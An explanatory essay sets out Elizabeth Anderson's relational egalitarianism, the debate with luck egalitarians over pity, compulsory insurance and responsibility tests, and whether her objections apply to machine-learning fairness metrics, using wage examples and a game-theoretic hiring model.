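The charge of pity also met objections. Arneson now defends a view on which a benefit to someone matters more the worse her life is going and the less she is to blame for that. He measures how well lives go on an absolute scale, so the view doesn't require comparing one person with another. Christiano distinguishes having less worth from having less to live on. Deaf people are at a disadvantage where most communication uses sound, and one can acknowledge this and pay to correct it without any view on whether deafness makes a life worse. Sobel gives the example of someone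 who gets a job in philosophy ahead of equally able and hard-working applicants. The person hired can think the others unlucky without thinking them inferior, and calling them unlucky implies, if anything, that he could have been in their place.

Anderson conceded that the idea of compensating for misfortune does not in itself express contempt, and that Arneson's priority for the badly off doesn't either. She limited the charge of contempt to cases where the misfortune consists in having qualities that others look down on, or where claimants have to prove that they are not responsible for their plight.

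The letter to the ugly shows what she means by the first of these. Social unattractiveness, unlike deafness, consists in other people's low opinion, so the state cannot certify it without making that opinion official. Knight replies that officials need to record only preferences, and that people can prefer their own qualities to someone else's without finding that person's pathetic. He adds that where the stigma of compensation would outweigh the benefit, as it may for the ugly, a sensible government would pay nothing. The distinction between preference and contempt is fair in general, but it helps little when someone is badly off because people find her repellent. And a government that withholds the money to spare her feelings still believes that her looks give her a claim to it. So this part of the argument holds against theories that compensate for every kind of bad luck. A luck egalitarian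 can escape it by limiting compensation to a list of goods such as income, health and mobility, but must then justify the limit.

Sobel also argued that the charge applies to Anderson's own view. She wants everyone to be able to appear in public without shame. In a rich country, that requires regular showers and changes of clothes, which only the rich might have in a poor country, so her standard also seems to compare people. Anderson answered that the standard depends on a society's norms for a dignified appearance, so nobody has to measure the worst off against the better off. Knight objects that the better off set those norms. He may be right, but Anderson's narrower charge concerned only inferior personal qualities, and a need that arises from other people's expectations is not such a quality.

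Anderson also argued that people with severe but very rare disabilities might get nothing under Dworkin's scheme, because it would not be rational to insure against so small a risk. Knight answers that rarer conditions cost less to insure against. If a condition strikes one person in a million and costs a million dollars to treat, a fair premium is one dollar. It is harder to dismiss her related objection that, if compensation depends on what insurance each person would have bought, a cautious blind person could be entitled to help that the state denies to an adventurous one.

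### Compulsory insurance

Most of the philosophers Anderson criticizes would make some insurance compulsory to save imprudent people from the worst outcomes. She accepts such schemes, and her own theory guarantees medical care to everyone, but she objects to the reason these philosophers give. If the state makes people insure themselves because they can't be trusted to look after their own interests, it treats them as "too stupid to run their lives". Arneson had argued, for instance, that foresight and strength of will depend partly on genes and upbringing, so society owes the imprudent protection against their own choices. The political theorist Amy Gutmann suggested to her that seat-belt laws are paternalistic but insult nobody. Anderson replied that those laws limit only a trivial liberty, whereas a state that takes a large part of people's income for social insurance owes them a more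 dignified explanation. Her own explanation is that citizens have a duty not to abandon one another, which nobody can cancel by agreeing to be left to die.

Arneson accepts that the insult is a real harm and weighs it against the gain in well-being. Christiano and Knight deny that there need be any insult. Christiano says that skipping insurance against an unlikely disaster can be perfectly prudent, so a state that requires insurance need not be correcting anyone's foolishness. It can require everyone to pay because others would otherwise have to rescue those who had not paid. Knight similarly writes a short speech in which a government tells its citizens that some people will fail to insure themselves, that a humane society will treat them anyway, and that it would be unfair to make the prudent pay for their treatment.

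This answers the objection. Anderson reasons similarly when she proposes taxing cigarettes to cover the cost of treating smokers. But only luck egalitarians who already accept that the uninsured driver has a claim to treatment can give this reply. If he had no such claim, others could refuse to pay for him, and there would be no free riding to prevent.

### Tests of responsibility

Under compulsory insurance, everyone pays in and is covered, so nobody has to explain why they need help. A state that compensates only for brute luck has to ask in each case whether the misfortune was the person's own doing, and Anderson thinks it has no business asking. If a man began to smoke as a soldier and now has lung cancer, officials would have to judge whether he should have resisted the influence of his comrades, advertising and the strain of combat, and whether he missed good chances to stop after the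 war. The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek had argued that rewarding merit forces people to live by others' judgments of how they ought to use their opportunities, and Anderson applies his argument to compensation. She adds that compensating only for brute luck rewards people for presenting themselves as helpless, and likens it to the Poor Laws, under which the poor could get relief only by accepting an inferior status.

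Roemer's method replaces the interrogation with statistics. It compares each smoker with others of the same sex, race, class and occupation. Two patients who each smoked for the median number of years in their group receive the same help, even if one median is eight years and the other is twenty-five. Anderson objects that the state would then officially hold different classes of citizens to different standards of responsible behaviour.

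Even a patient and tactful official would have no agreed way to decide these cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* distinguishes luck in how our actions turn out, in the circumstances we face, in the kind of people we are, and in the earlier causes of what we do. Thomas Nagel, one of Anderson's targets, thought that once we count all of these, the part of life free of luck shrinks "to an extensionless point".

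Knight sees nothing demeaning in the tests, because any insurer asks its customers not to lie, and an honest claimant has no reason to be ashamed of a misfortune that could have happened to anyone. Anderson's December reply explains why even an honest claimant may be humiliated. A woman in a badly paid job can normally let others suppose that she cares about things other than money, but to get compensation for lack of talent, she would have to establish that she could not have done better. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff made a similar point about unemployed people who lose their benefits unless they show that they tried to find work and failed. An insurer asks only whether the house burned down, but in these cases it is the honest claimant who is humiliated, because she has to prove something about herself that she would rather keep private.

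Arneson's better reply is that his principles require officials to count the harm an inquiry does, and to use rough proxies or ask nothing where the harm exceeds the benefit. A luck egalitarian who follows him would make few such inquiries, which removes most of the practical objection. But this reply treats humiliation as one harm among others, while Anderson thinks that respect rules out some reasons for state action whatever their effect on welfare. An official must also still judge whether a claimant is blameless whenever a benefit depends on it.

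Anderson's own scheme also requires tests. She expects people who can work to do so, or to care for dependants, in return for a decent income. Officials must therefore decide whether someone who claims disability support is unable to hold down a job or only pretending, and people who really are unemployable will have to show it. But officials need to know only what claimants can do now, not how they became unable to work.

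## What does it mean for people to relate as equals?

Anderson calls her theory democratic equality. Its negative aim is to end oppression, and its positive aim is a community whose members relate to one another as equals. She takes both aims from the history of egalitarian movements. Defenders of slavery, caste and aristocracy ranked people by birth, and thought that those of higher rank were entitled to exclude the others, order them about or use violence against them. The movements that fought these systems claimed that every competent adult can take moral responsibility, cooperate with others on just terms and form a view of what makes a good life. They did not claim that everyone is equally talented or virtuous.

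Anderson needs both aims, equal citizenship and escape from oppression. Egalitarians who cared only about equal citizenship could not object to forced genital cutting, by which men control women's sexuality in private life. Nor would they object to the glass ceiling for already privileged women if their only concern were escaping oppression.

### Three kinds of hierarchy

In 1999, Anderson took her list of the forms of oppression from the political theorist Iris Marion Young. In her 2012 chapter "Equality", she instead distinguishes hierarchies of domination, esteem and standing. Her lectures, *Challenges to Creating an Egalitarian Society* (Anderson, 2024), define a social hierarchy as a lasting inequality between groups, kept in place by laws, norms and habits.

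In a hierarchy of domination, some people have power over others and don't have to answer to them for how they use it. They can have this power without giving orders. For example, landowners forbid a homeless man to sleep on their property, and a local law forbids him to sleep in the park. He may find no public toilet, and the shelter has its own rules. Each restriction may be modest, and no one person is in charge of him, but together the owners, police and officials control most of what he does.

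In a hierarchy of esteem, people honour some groups and hold others in contempt. Some states have given same-sex couples a civil partnership with all the legal rights of marriage, while keeping the word "marriage" for heterosexual couples. In *Durable Social Hierarchies*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Anderson argues that the separate name is meant to mark same-sex couples as inferior. Contempt takes different forms. People patronize and ignore groups they think incompetent, and distrust and police groups they think hostile.

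Standing concerns whose interests count when other people make decisions. Anderson's example is police officers who forgive the rich even serious offences but fine the poor under petty ordinances that exist only to raise money. Low standing doesn't require ill will. An architect who designs a town hall without a ramp may never have thought about people in wheelchairs. Other writers usually list wealth as the third kind of hierarchy, but Anderson prefers standing because things other than wealth, such as power, also make others pay attention to a person's interests.

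The same groups usually rank highest in all three, but not always. Under coverture, the legal doctrine that placed a wife under her husband's authority, a woman who married into money could look down on workers and still be powerless at home. Egalitarians therefore have several aims. In a passage that emptywheel's *Inequality in Social Relationships* (2019) quotes, Anderson lists equal treatment by the state and civil society, recognition of everyone's equal dignity, and equal votes and access to politics.

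Her definition does not cover every chain of command, since firms and government offices need managers, although she thinks social hierarchies often grow in such offices. It also leaves out isolated bad luck and some kinds of discrimination. The SSRC essay describes an employer who unconsciously favours an applicant for wearing his favourite colour. The decision is unjustified, but Anderson thinks it irrelevant to equality because it does not push anyone into a lower-ranking group. The rejected applicants still have a fair complaint, but they must base it on another principle, such as careers open to talents. Conversely, a boss who sexually harasses men and women alike dominates them all without discriminating between them.

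### Justifying oneself to others

Besides the negative aim of ending these hierarchies, Anderson's theory includes a positive test for equality. Two people are equals when each accepts a duty to justify their conduct by principles acceptable to the other, and when both take it for granted that they will consult and recognize each other. In public discussion, this means that anyone may take part, that others must listen and reply, and that nobody has to grovel to be heard. People may stop listening to someone who keeps lying or refuses to argue fairly, but they must first give that person the benefit of the doubt, and must leave them a way to earn their way back into the discussion.

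In her December 1999 reply, Anderson explains that by "acceptable" principles she means those that reasonable people could will together if they regarded one another as moral equals. If the word meant whatever people happen to accept, a slaveholder could veto abolition. The test therefore assumes equality, as she acknowledges, and it will not persuade somebody who thinks that some people are born to serve. It can help people who accept moral equality work out what they owe one another.

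In *The Fundamental Disagreement between Luck Egalitarians and Relational Egalitarians*, Anderson (2010) traces the disagreement to this idea of justification. Luck egalitarians think a sound argument is enough to justify a claim of justice, whoever makes or hears it, whereas relational egalitarians think a claim of justice is something one person addresses to another who has to answer for his conduct. Luck egalitarians therefore object to unequal shares when the inequality is accidental, while Anderson objects when it reflects, embodies or causes inequality of authority, status or standing.

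Suppose one island has good rain and another has a drought, and the islanders have never dealt with each other. A luck egalitarian can call the difference in their harvests unjust. On Anderson's view, natural good and bad luck are neither just nor unjust, and questions of justice begin with what people do about them. The first island would still have to help if the second began to starve, because she recognizes a humanitarian duty to relieve famine anywhere in the world.

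Knight doubts that the contrast is real. Anderson would give disabled people extra resources so that they can get about, and he thinks this amounts to correcting a natural injustice. She can reply that people decide to build stairs, but this reply justifies ramps better than it justifies wheelchairs. The two theories will often help the same person, but for different reasons. On Anderson's view, a woman who cannot walk may ask for a wheelchair because she is a citizen who must be able to move around in public, and nobody has to decide whether she has had worse natural luck than her neighbours.

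### What a citizen can count on

Anderson uses the economist Amartya Sen's idea of capabilities to describe what people need to relate as equals. A functioning is something a person is or does, such as being healthy or taking part in local life. A person's capabilities are the functionings they could achieve with the abilities, resources and social conditions they have. Sen left open which capabilities society must guarantee. It would be odd if equality required the state to pay for card lessons or holidays in Tahiti because some people want them. Anderson limits the guarantee to what people need to escape oppression and to function in three roles.

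| Role | Guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Human being | Food, shelter, clothing and medical care; freedom of thought and movement; the confidence to judge for oneself | The diet of a gourmet |
| Participant in cooperation | Education to develop one's talents; free choice of occupation; access to the means of production; fair value for one's work, and recognition of it | An income for people who could work but prefer the beach |
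| Citizen | The vote and free speech; roads, post, transport and telecommunications; a private place to live; the ability to appear in public without shame | Skill at cards |

Social meaning affects what goes into the middle column. Pet food might keep a person alive, but others see people who have to eat it as less than human, so the guarantee covers food that one could decently serve to guests. Skill at cards is not included because a society can easily ensure that nobody's status depends on it. If a town's leading families did all their public business at the card table, card lessons would presumably be included.

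People are guaranteed access, but they don't have to use it. For instance, someone can join a religious group that stays out of politics.

It also guarantees that people have enough to relate as equals. A few things must be strictly equal, above all the number of votes each citizen has. With most others, some people can have more without affecting anyone's standing. An American needs to read English to deal with others as an equal, but does not need to know a foreign language or be able to interpret difficult literary theory. Someone in a country where public life is conducted in several languages might need to read more than one.

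Finally, the guarantee lasts for a whole life, and people can't lose it through one bad gamble or sell it. Anderson regards a contract to become somebody's slave as void even if both parties signed it willingly. She answers the charge of paternalism as she does for compulsory insurance, by saying that the rule rests on what other people owe. Following Kant, she holds that a person's dignity does not depend on anyone's wishes, including that person's own, so others may not do certain things to people even with their permission.

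Covering only certain goods also limits the cost. A smoker with lung cancer gets treatment, but no compensation for her dread of dying or for the pleasures she misses in hospital. Owners of holiday homes on a flood plain get enough relief to get back on their feet, but not a new villa.

Arneson objected to such a list. If a wheelchair user would rather have money for an expensive religious ritual, he doubted that the state could favour mobility over worship without taking sides about what makes life good. Anderson replies that the weight of a claim depends on what is claimed, not on how much the claimant cares about it. People can recognize that shutting a wheelchair user out of a public school shows more disrespect than shutting her out of an amusement park, whatever they think of schooling or amusement. Her reply is plausible for such clear cases, but it will not rank every pair of capabilities.

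The other difficulty is that some people are so severely disabled that bringing them up to the threshold would consume enormous resources, and some could not reach it however much was spent. Anderson answers that a community of equals is an ideal and not an absolute requirement, and that society must be able to justify any compromise to everyone, especially the people it leaves worst off. Since Sen found that even some very poor societies provide decent nutrition, health and literacy to nearly everyone, she thinks rich countries may allow exceptions only at the margins. But she gives no rule for deciding when the cost is too high, so the threshold is less firm than the word "guarantee" suggests.

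### Why distribution still matters

Anderson's threshold requires that everyone have enough money to avoid living at somebody else's mercy, and some people need more than others to reach it. Large gaps can be dangerous even when everyone has enough, because money can buy political influence and social rank. Anderson thinks that the acceptable amount of income inequality depends partly on how easily the rich can buy such advantages. A country with strict limits on campaign spending could tolerate larger fortunes than one where donors choose the candidates.

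Where such barriers hold, Anderson does not object to great wealth in itself. She wrote that her family was comfortable enough that only envy could make her resent Bill Gates's fortune, as long as the super-rich did not use their money to undermine democracy or oppress people. She still favours taxing him at a higher rate, because she thinks citizens should bear roughly equal burdens. He would never notice the difference between a 25% and a 35% tax rate on income above $60,000, but an ordinary middle-class family would.

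Anderson also has a reason, unrelated to luck, to narrow the gap between high and low wages. She regards the economy as a joint product, in which each person's output depends on everyone else's work. Executives could not close so many deals if they had to answer their own telephones, and Michael Jordan could not have scored so many baskets if nobody had swept the court. This dependence supports paying receptionists and cleaners more, though it does not determine how much more.

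### Inequality above the threshold

Knight thinks this is far too little. He argues that "the staunchest conservative" could accept what the first and third roles guarantee, and that most of what the second guarantees is little better. He thinks a worker might receive fair value for her labour and still earn less than the British or American minimum wage. Anderson's theory would then guarantee people at most the position of the lower working class, and would allow parents to pass every larger advantage on to their children.

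Knight partly misreads Anderson. He takes "basic capabilities" to mean food, shelter, clothing and the like, but her list includes the education to develop one's talents and enough independence not to live at the mercy of an employer or a husband. It is hard to see how somebody earning less than the minimum wage would have that. He also says that she wants citizens to be equal only in their formal rights and number of votes, and that she has no argument about money turning into political power. She makes that argument in her 1999 article and repeats it in her reply to the symposium.

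But Knight's main objection still stands. Imagine two women who both have good schooling, secure jobs and medical care. One inherits ten houses and the other inherits nothing. If the heiress doesn't gain power over the other woman, higher rank or special influence on the government, Anderson finds no injustice between them. Knight does, because neither woman caused the difference. He quotes Thomas Nagel's remark that the gap between the lower and upper middle class raises the same kind of concern as gaps further down. Following Arneson, he adds that money above the threshold may determine whether someone can achieve her life's ambition.

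Relational egalitarians can answer Knight by pointing out that inheritances usually change how people relate to each other. This is a better answer than the charge of envy, which is as weak against Knight as it was against Dworkin. Someone who owns ten houses is a landlord, and large fortunes buy schooling, contacts and political access, so a relational egalitarian would have reason to tax most of the fortunes that trouble Knight. The better a society can keep money from influencing politics and public esteem, the less this narrows the practical disagreement. The disagreement in principle remains, because Anderson's theory does not explain why the difference between the two women would be unfair in itself, as some people think it is.

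One might try to combine luck egalitarianism with relational equality, for example by counting being treated as an equal among the goods that people should not lose through bad luck. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argued in 2015 that the relational critics had not damaged luck egalitarianism and that it could accommodate most of what they wanted. *Unequally Egalitarian*, a reply to him, defends the relational view and argues that the aims and foundations of luck egalitarianism are still unsatisfactory.

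The contract into slavery shows why this does not capture everything. Suppose a man sells himself into lifelong service, knowing exactly what he is doing, for a price he thinks generous. Bad luck plays no part, so even a luck egalitarian who counts social standing as a good has no egalitarian objection. Anderson does, because one man is now the master of another. The two inheritances pose the opposite problem for her, so neither theory can be reduced to the other.

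A person can still value both relating as equals and correcting for luck, as separate ideals. Anderson's 2010 argument makes this look difficult, because she thinks relational and luck egalitarians disagree about what it takes to justify any claim of justice. But someone could agree with her about what people may demand of one another and also think that an inequality caused by luck is unfair, and worth reducing where that can be done without taking away anyone's dignity. The two ideals conflict when reducing the inequality would require the humiliating tests that Anderson objects to, and anyone who holds both has to say when, if ever, correcting for luck should take priority.

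### Another meaning of "relational"

Some writers on AI use the word "relational" for a different idea. Birhane (2021), in *Algorithmic injustice*, proposes a relational ethics for data science. It draws on Black feminist thought, the sub-Saharan African philosophy of ubuntu, the Russian thinker Mikhail Bakhtin and "enactive" cognitive science, which treats knowing as something people do by engaging with the world and one another. On this view, people become who they are through their relations with others, and knowledge grows out of lived experience. Birhane contrasts this view with a "rational" tradition, from Plato through Descartes and Newton, that prizes detached and universal knowledge.

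People who work with data should therefore start from the needs and testimony of those whom a system harms most. They should stop treating bias as a departure from a single correct description of the world and assuming that better data could fix it permanently. They should try to understand why a pattern exists before using it to predict, and recognize that sorting people changes society as well as describing it.

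Birhane and Anderson share a concern with unequal power, and Anderson also thinks women have unequal standing when people discount their testimony about rape and harassment. But Anderson's claim about what equality is does not depend on any view of how selves or knowledge come about. Her method also belongs to the tradition that Birhane criticizes, since she draws on Kant and Rawls to look for general principles that all reasonable people could accept. Birhane expects ideas of fairness to keep changing with time and place, and gives concrete experience priority over abstract theory.

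Birhane and Anderson have different starting points, even where they would agree about a case. Birhane cites research showing that software for detecting pedestrians makes more mistakes with dark-skinned people. She would begin with the people at risk and ask what the product is for and who gains from it before trying to even out the errors. Anderson's theory focuses on whether the makers gave some pedestrians' safety less weight than others', and whether they could justify their choices to the people crossing the road.

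## Do Anderson's objections apply to fairness metrics?

Anderson was writing about philosophers and welfare states, not software. Fish and Stark (2022), in *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair*, argue that her objections apply to fairness metrics too. Most of their paper concerns a mathematical model of hiring, but the argument behind it is philosophical:

1. Fairness metrics require an equal distribution of something, such as approvals or errors, and largely put theories of equality of opportunity into code.
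2. Anderson found two faults in such theories. They neglect the social equality of some people, such as unpaid carers, and they place people under paternalistic oversight.
3. Metrics have both faults. An employer can satisfy them while treating everyone badly, and whoever runs the system decides who deserves equal treatment.

Fish and Stark add that small changes to a metric won't help, because the objections apply to individual and counterfactual fairness as well as to the group metrics.

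### The link to luck egalitarianism

The first premise relies on Heidari and colleagues, who matched equalized odds with Rawls and predictive value parity with luck egalitarianism. A longer version of Fish and Stark's paper mistakenly reverses these pairings. The error matters because Anderson criticized luck egalitarianism, not Rawls, and only predictive value parity is even loosely linked to luck egalitarianism.

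Khan and colleagues give a stronger reason to doubt the premise. They argue that the usual metrics express only views about what makes a single contest fair. If they are right, Anderson does not object to those views, since she wants careers to be open to talents.

Metrics also don't measure luck or responsibility. A luck egalitarian would want to know whether a borrower defaulted because she gambled or because her employer closed. A lender checking equalized odds records only that she defaulted. Fish and Stark describe a sensitive feature as one for which people shouldn't be held responsible, which sounds luck egalitarian. But an employer can check for bias against Muslims without believing that religion is unchosen.

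So fairness metrics do not have these faults just because luck egalitarianism does. In Anderson's argument, the carer gets no help because others regard her poverty as her own choice, but computing an error rate does not require that judgment. The two charges could still be true of metrics for other reasons.

### Equally bad treatment

Suppose a delivery firm uses software to set wages for 100 applicants from each of two groups. Sixty in the first group and 40 in the second would do the job well. A full-time worker needs $12 an hour for rent, food and other necessities, but the software offers everyone $6.

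Offering every applicant $6 satisfies statistical parity, because both groups get the same offers. It satisfies equalized odds, because good workers get $6 in both groups, and so do the other workers. It also satisfies individual fairness, because no two applicants get different offers, and counterfactual fairness, because nobody would have got a different offer as a member of the other group.

To satisfy calibration, the firm has to change its offers, because 60% of the people offered $6 in the first group would do the job well, but only 40% in the second. It can offer $6 to the good workers and $5 to the rest, so that everyone offered $6 is a good worker, whichever group they belong to. These offers violate statistical parity but still satisfy equalized odds, even though nobody can live on either wage.

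Fish and Stark are therefore right that an employer can satisfy these metrics and treat everyone badly. Anderson would object to the $6 wage without comparing workers with one another. She holds that a society must not, if it can avoid it, pay so little for any job that someone doing it full time lacks basic capabilities. But she gives this duty to society as a whole, which could meet it with a minimum wage, tax credits or better training. So her view doesn't require every test of an employer's software to detect low pay, just as an audit for theft isn't flawed because it doesn't show whether a firm pays its staff well. The objection does count against anyone who takes a satisfied metric as proof that a firm treats people fairly, a mistake that the name "fairness metric" encourages.

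The first charge also concerns people who employers believe have poor alternatives. Fish and Stark mention stay-at-home carers, fast-food workers and package delivery workers. An employer may offer such people less simply because it expects them to accept.

Fairness metrics protect carers only when caring is more common in one of the groups being compared. Suppose a firm normally offers $15 an hour, but offers $9 to anyone who has spent years out of paid work caring for relatives. If 40 of 100 women and 10 of 100 men have done so, 60 women and 90 men get the higher offer, and a statistical parity check by gender will show the difference. A check by race will show no difference if former carers are equally common in each racial group. If the firm recruits only former carers and offers them all $9, no comparison among its applicants will reveal a problem.

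*Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality* (2024), a later paper on hiring markets, continues this line of criticism. It cites Anderson on the limits of a purely distributional view of equality and notes that earlier critics had not focused on modelling where other kinds of inequality come from, particularly in markets. Its model shows how discrimination can arise between workers of equal ability.

Other critics have reached a similar conclusion without appealing to relational equality. According to *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), most tools in the field treat fairness as reducing gaps between groups, and they commonly do this by levelling down, which means making the better-off group worse off. A firm that pays one group $12 and the other $6, for example, can achieve parity by paying everyone $6. The paper calls this approach "strict egalitarianism by default" and objects that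 it values equality while ignoring the other goods of distributive justice.

The $6 wage passes because the metrics measure only gaps, which suggests a different diagnosis from Fish and Stark's objection that the metrics are about distribution. A rule that everyone must earn at least $12 is also about distribution, and the $6 wage would break it.

### Adding a minimum

Such rules already exist in formal terms. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) includes a "sufficientarian" criterion, which requires every group's expected utility to be above a threshold $t$. In its simplest form:

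$$E[U\mid A=a]>t\quad\text{for every group } a$$

Here $U$ is the benefit a person gets from the decision. If $U$ is the hourly wage and $t$ is above $6, the firm's offer fails in both groups.

However, the criterion covers only group averages. A firm that paid half of each group $20 and the other half $6 would pay each group an average of $13, although half its workers couldn't live on their pay. To protect them, the minimum has to apply to each person. Fish and Stark include such a minimum in their definition of unfairness. They also concede that existing methods would be enough if the only complaint were that equal opportunity is useless when nobody gets sufficient resources, because one could choose the rule that maximizes people's average or lowest welfare. They maintain that such methods still have both of the faults Anderson identified, but give little argument for this.

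Anderson agrees that there should be a minimum, but thinks it should consist of particular goods, not a general level of welfare. She imagines a woman whose negligent driving causes a crash that injures her leg and kills her son. Losing her son may hurt her far more than going without surgery, and may leave her below any threshold of welfare. Anderson thinks society still owes her no compensation for her grief, but does owe her the surgery, even if she would stay above the threshold without it.

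The same distinction matters for the $6 wage. A courier whose husband earns a good salary may live comfortably and so meet a minimum level of welfare. She would still depend on him for her living, which is what troubled Anderson about unpaid carers, so a minimum wage would help her more than a welfare minimum would.

Even a firm that pays a minimum wage may treat its workers badly in other ways. It could pay everyone $12 and dismiss anyone who complains. In her 2010 article, Anderson wrote that "justice is fundamentally a virtue of agents, not a distributive pattern." *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* quotes this line to argue that treating similar people similarly is not enough for a relational egalitarian. A pattern with a minimum is better than one without, but the same argument applies to it, because the firm may still refuse to answer to its workers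 for what it does.

Defenders of substantive equality of opportunity can answer much of the first objection by giving up the metrics and keeping the doctrine, which applies to a person's whole life as well as to single decisions. As Khan and colleagues explain, Rawls also combined fair opportunity with two other principles. Equal basic liberties take priority over it, and it takes priority over a rule that social inequalities must be to the greatest benefit of the worst off. A follower of Rawls could therefore object to the $6 wage if it enriches the firm's owners and does nothing for the worst off.

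This is a good defence of Rawls, but it relies on his other principles. A society in which everybody had the same bleak prospects would satisfy fair equality of opportunity.

Joseph Fishkin's theory of opportunity, which he calls "opportunity pluralism," addresses the problem of poor alternatives more directly. He wants societies to open up many paths to a good life, so that less depends on any one contest. A courier who has several other ways to earn a living can turn down $6 an hour. One can accept Anderson's critique and still care about opportunity. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021), for example, treats Fishkin and Anderson as complementary guides to dilemmas about equality, including the conflict between fairness metrics.

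Equality of opportunity cannot cover treatment in which nothing is being awarded. Khan and colleagues say that their doctrines apply only where somebody distributes a desirable outcome on the basis of relevant qualifications, so the doctrines do not apply to a manager who humiliates all the couriers he has fairly hired.

### Who decides who is equal?

The second charge is that people who run a system control what equal treatment means. Fish and Stark point to three choices they make.

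Equalized odds depends on the data chosen to define a good outcome. Suppose a firm counts workers as good if they stay for two years. Someone who left after one year to nurse her father then counts as a bad worker, and equalized odds does not require the firm to treat people like her as well as those who stayed.

The firm also chooses the sensitive features. It may compare men with women and never compare disabled applicants with others.

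Finally, the firm chooses who can skip the software. If it hires 20 of 100 applicants from each group through the software, the software satisfies statistical parity. But the directors may also hire 30 people on personal recommendation, 27 of them from one group. The firm has then hired 47 people from that group and 23 from the other, though the software still satisfies statistical parity.

Somebody has to make most of these choices, and ignoring a feature is also a choice. Khan and colleagues describe "Ban the Box", an American campaign to stop employers from asking about criminal records on job applications. Field studies found that employers without this information guessed from group membership instead. Young Black men with no record did worse, while white applicants with a record got the benefit of the doubt. Discretion alone is therefore a weak objection to metrics, but its abuse can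 be a serious one, as with the firm's 30 private hires.

"Paternalism" is the wrong word for this abuse. Anderson uses it for a state that restricts people's freedom because it thinks it knows their interests better than they do. A firm that counts only long-serving staff as good workers is looking after its own interests. The firm would be paternalistic if it hid night shifts from mothers because it thought they would be happier working days. A bank would be paternalistic if it refused a loan to a woman who could repay it, to save her from worrying about debt.

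Fish and Stark describe Anderson as objecting to paternalistic oversight "in order to determine moral desert". This conflates her objection to paternalism with her separate objection to intrusive judgments of blame.

Anderson's complaint about intrusive judgment fits some of the firm's choices. The woman who nursed her father does worse because the firm, in effect, disapproves of how she used her time. Anderson accepts that every employer has to judge whether applicants can do the job, but she objects when employers also judge how applicants ought to have lived. Group metrics add a smaller intrusion, since checking them requires someone to record each applicant's race, gender or other sensitive feature.

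Anderson's objection to domination is the closest match. The firm can change its definition of a good worker, drop a group from its checks or exempt its friends, all without explaining itself to the people affected. Anderson counts private domination as a loss of freedom even when people consented to the relationship, so the objection still holds if applicants agreed to the firm's terms.

The domination is more serious the more people need the firm. An applicant with ten other employers to try is hardly in its power, but one may be if every employer in town uses the same software. Law can also limit a firm's discretion. American lenders, for example, may not discriminate by race, whatever features they would prefer to check. Publishing the definitions and letting applicants challenge them would reduce the domination further, even if the metric stayed the same.

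Fish and Stark's alternative avoids some of these problems. Nobody has to prove the couriers are good at their jobs, or record their race, before calling a wage of $6 unfair. But their definition requires a line between acceptable and unacceptable outcomes, and they assume both sides agree where it is. Employers and couriers often won't agree, and then somebody has to decide whether the minimum should be $12 or $9. If the employer decides, the couriers are as much subject to its discretion as they were under the metrics.

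## Can an unequal relationship be defined mathematically?

Anderson's idea is difficult to put into mathematics because it concerns how people regard and answer to one another, which is harder to write down than an amount of money. Fish and Stark therefore describe one relationship that they think is plainly unequal, model it as a game, and build a definition of unfairness from its features, without trying to define relational equality. They compare this with earlier research on data privacy, in which Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim defined "blatant non-privacy" without defining privacy. Readers who reject Anderson's theory can still accept the result if they agree that the example is unfair.

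### The hiring game

A candidate who needs work applies for a job at a firm, whose software uses her application to set a wage offer $w$ between 0 and 3. If she accepts, the firm's payoff is $2-w$ and hers is $w-1$. The two payoffs add up to 1, the surplus, or total gain, from her doing the job. A wage of 1 just covers what she needs, so she breaks even. At 1.5 the two sides share the surplus equally, and at 2 the firm breaks even.

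If she refuses, the firm looks for someone else and she looks for another job. Economists call what each side can get this way its outside option. Fish and Stark treat the market as a third player with a fixed strategy. It sets $o_F$, the wage the firm would have to pay a replacement, and $o_C$, the wage the candidate would earn elsewhere. The firm's payoff is then $2-o_F$ and the candidate's is $o_C-1$. A candidate who finds nothing earns 0 and has a payoff of $-1$.

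Neither side sees these outside wages before deciding, so their decisions depend on their beliefs. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution of a game, each player does as well as possible given their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct, even about what others would do in situations that never arise. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) drops that last requirement, so players must be right only about what actually happens. Someone who avoids a restaurant because she thinks the food is bad will never find out that it is good, so her mistake can last indefinitely.

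Suppose the market would pay 1.5, but the firm and the candidate both believe it would pay 0.4. The firm offers 0.4. The candidate expects a payoff of $-0.6$ whether she accepts or refuses, so she accepts. The firm thinks that she would refuse anything lower and that a replacement would also cost 0.4, so it has no reason to change its offer. Because she accepts, neither finds out what the market would have paid.

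Now suppose both know the truth and the firm still offers 0.4. The candidate refuses, because she can earn 1.5 elsewhere. The firm hires somebody else for 1.5, the same amount it would have had to pay her, so it too has no reason to change its offer.

| | Both believe the market pays 0.4 | Both know it pays 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Software's offer | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Candidate's answer | accepts | refuses |
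| Candidate's payoff | −0.6 | 0.5 |
| Firm's payoff | 1.6 | 0.5 |

Fish and Stark prove a general version of each case. For mistaken beliefs (their Proposition 3.1), let $r$ be what the firm thinks a replacement would cost, $s$ what the firm thinks the candidate could earn elsewhere, and $c$ what she thinks she could earn elsewhere. If $r\ge s\ge c$, there is a self-confirming equilibrium in which the firm offers $s$ and she accepts, because she doesn't expect to earn more elsewhere. The firm won't offer more because it thinks $s$ is enough, and it won't offer less because it thinks she would leave and a replacement would cost at least $s$. Setting $c=s=w$ and $r=3$ makes any wage $w$ up to 3 an equilibrium, whatever she could really earn elsewhere.

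Suppose that beliefs are correct (Proposition 3.2) and $o_F\le o_C$. The firm then offers any wage up to $o_F$, and the candidate accepts only if the offer is at least $o_C$. This is a Nash equilibrium because she has no reason to take less than she can earn elsewhere, and the firm has no reason to pay her more than a replacement would cost.

The software makes the same offer in both cases, so no test of the offers alone can distinguish the cases. Fish and Stark conclude that unfairness is a property of the whole market, including people's beliefs, and that blaming only the firm would be wrong.

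This conclusion is sound but narrow, because an auditor who also knew which candidates had accepted could distinguish the two cases. The firm also behaves no better in the second case, where the candidate escapes a bad offer only because she knows she can refuse it. One could therefore reasonably say that the offer was unfair in both cases but harmful only in the first.

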